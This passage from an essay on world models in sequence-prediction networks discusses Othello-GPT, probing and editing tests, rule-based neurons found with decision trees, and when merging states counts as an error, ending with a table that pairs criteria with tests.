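An Othello network could work out the board correctly in its middle layers but never use it in its output step, which gives every unplayed square the same probability. A linear probe would recover the board perfectly, and the board is not trivial to compute from the input, so the network would have a learned world model. Yet it would give most of its probability to illegal moves, and editing its representation of the board would not change its predictions. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* includes an abstract version of this case, in which the output depends on only half of the activations and the world model is in the other half. Balogh and Jelasity believe that most of their chess models are close to this case, although their evidence is indirect.

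If a researcher replaced the same network's output step and trained the new one to predict which player has more discs, the new step could learn quickly from the board in the middle layers. Good transfer to a new task therefore doesn't show that the original predictions used the state.

A lookup table is the reverse case. Suppose the walker on the five-position line makes only ten moves. There are 29,524 possible sequences of up to nine moves, so a table with one row for each, listing the valid next moves, would predict perfectly and pass both the compression and distinction tests. But if the rows are numbered at random and the only internal activity is the current row number, no simple probe can find the walker's position for rows it wasn't trained on. The table meets the predictive criterion without representing the position in any form that could be reused. It also shows why Mitchell asks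 for compression, since five positions could replace nearly 30,000 rows.

Editing can produce both false positives and false negatives. Suppose a network takes its predictions from such a table but also keeps a record of the position, which overrides the table whenever the two disagree. In ordinary use they never disagree, so deleting the record would not change the predictions. If a researcher edits the record, however, the predictions change to match the edited position. Another network might keep three copies of the position and use the majority value. It relies on the position for every prediction, but editing any one copy has no effect.

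A network can also simulate moves perfectly and still have the wrong current state. Suppose it correctly predicts the result of any move from any given position, but tracks the walker as if it had started at position 2 instead of 1. It would then rule out a move to the right when the walker is actually at position 4. The first Othello network has the opposite problem. It tracks the current board correctly but can't usefully predict what may follow.

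### A board computed by many local rules

Mitchell's doubts about Othello-GPT rest largely on a 2024 investigation by student researchers, which she describes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*. The students examined how the model computes the board from the moves and the legal moves from the board. They found many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board, rather than a single procedure. They conjectured that the model works out the colours of the discs by adding up such rules.

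One neuron, for example, roughly follows this rule: if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is usually right, because a move to A4 often outflanks the discs on B4 and C4. But the move may be legal only because of discs in another direction. B4 and C4 then keep their colours, and other neurons have to correct the shift. Some neurons respond mainly to how far the game has gone, and favour squares that tend to become playable late.

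*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* tested this account on a larger scale. For each neuron, the researchers fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move, to predict how active the neuron would be. In layer 5, the trees predicted activity well ($R^2$ above 0.7) for 913 of 2,048 neurons, or about 45%. The model still predicted legal moves accurately when trees replaced the well-predicted neurons in whole layers. Removing those neurons instead sharply reduced its accuracy.

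The researchers also switched off the neurons that responded to one pattern that makes a move legal. For squares outside the central four-by-four block, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions with that pattern, compared with 8% of positions where a different pattern made the move legal. So the neurons help apply the rules their trees describe, but in most positions something else keeps the move's probability from falling that far.

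These results support only part of the students' account. The neurons that follow simple rules are concentrated in layers 5 and 6, which turn the board into legal moves. Earlier layers, which build the board, seem to distribute the computation over many neurons, and the paper cites work by Maar on mechanisms that pass flips from one move to the next as an example of what its trees would miss. The trees also test at most four conditions in a row, so a neuron that follows a longer rule could appear to follow none. The conjecture about how the model computes the colours is therefore less well supported than the finding about legal moves. Local rules are to be expected at the later stage, because the legality of an Othello move depends on a local pattern, a suitable line of discs next to it.

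Researchers differ on whether a board computed in this way counts as a representation. Mitchell compares it to Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the planets' positions fairly well but were neither simple nor easy to adapt. Beckmann and Queloz accept the same findings but still credit the model with dynamic understanding of the board. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) goes further and attributes to Othello-GPT an internal model of the rules as well. The minimal definition does not settle the question, because it concerns what the activations contain, not how the network computed it.

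The design of transformers requires some form of parallel computation. At any layer, attention can read earlier positions only at the same depth, so the early layers at the latest move can't use the finished board from the move before, which exists only in later layers. With eight layers and up to 59 moves to process, Othello-GPT can't play through the game one move at a time as a person would. A long list of local checks is compatible with a simple general rule, because even a short computer program for finding legal moves runs a separate check for each square and direction.

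Comparing the checks on different squares would be more informative. If the rule for A4 reappears at other squares along the edge, shifted but with the same exceptions, the list is one general rule written out many times. If each square has its own exceptions, Mitchell's comparison is apt. *From States to Dynamics* reports that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves rises to 7.1% by move 58. These errors alone don't settle the question, because rules that are only usually right would produce them, but so would a general method that needed more layers than the model has.

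The local rules matter little for the narrower claim that the model represents the board. They are relevant to whether the model could handle a new version of the game, but that claim needs its own test.

### Is it an error to merge states that the task never separates?

If no continuation separates two states, merging them is correct by the standard of the smallest automaton. The case is harder when some continuation would separate the states but the model's task never separates them.

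Suppose each sequence describes a walk along a line of 1,000 positions, with a first token that names the starting position and 100 moves after it. A walker who starts at 500 or 501 can't reach either end, so a model that treats the two starts as the same never makes a mistake. But a long enough walk in one direction would distinguish the two starts, so by the 2024 criterion of Vafa and colleagues the model represents the line incorrectly. One of the definitions that Mitchell quotes requires causal structure only as far as an agent's tasks need it, and by that definition the model has left out a distinction that its task doesn't require.

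The merger isn't an error under the minimal definition either, because the researcher chooses what $M$ contains, just as a floor plan for a robot vacuum cleaner can leave out the colour of the furniture. A model that merges 500 and 501 lacks a world model of exact positions but may have one of approximate positions.

Beckmann and Queloz discuss another approach, on which training gives internal states functions because it keeps the states that help with prediction. If a state whose function is to indicate one thing becomes active for another, that is an error. Training on 100-move walks gives no state the function of separating 500 from 501, so on this view the model isn't misrepresenting anything.

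Models sometimes encode details they don't need for the next prediction, as when Othello models encode discs that have no effect on the next move. Beckmann and Queloz write that a model will never learn a distinction that doesn't help with next-token prediction. This can be true only if the distinction may help at a later token or in another sequence.

Whether a merger is an error therefore depends on which continuations the model is supposed to handle, so a claim that a model represents a state should specify them. The merger doesn't hurt predictions of 100-move walks, but it is a mistake if the model is used to draw a map of the line, and measuring the model's accuracy on the walks would not reveal it.

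### Criteria and tests

Each row pairs a criterion with the relevant tests. The last column gives something a model may still lack after passing them.

| Criterion | Most direct test | Weaker evidence | What the model may still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state can be decoded | A probe, compared with what simple facts about the input predict | Similar activations in different models | Any use of the state in its predictions |
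| Edits change predictions correctly | Edits checked against the rules for the edited state | Checking whether illegal moves are legal on the decoded board | Reliance on the edited information in ordinary use |
| Predictions fit all continuations | Compression and distinction tests, and searches for illegal moves | Next-token accuracy, compared with a model that ignores the state | A reusable internal record of the state |
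| The state guides new learning | Fine-tuning on labels that depend on the state | Probes on the layers that fine-tuning relies on | Correct predictions on the original task |
| The model can simulate actions | Questions about hypothetical moves or changed rules | Probes for the legality or results of moves | Correct knowledge of the current state |
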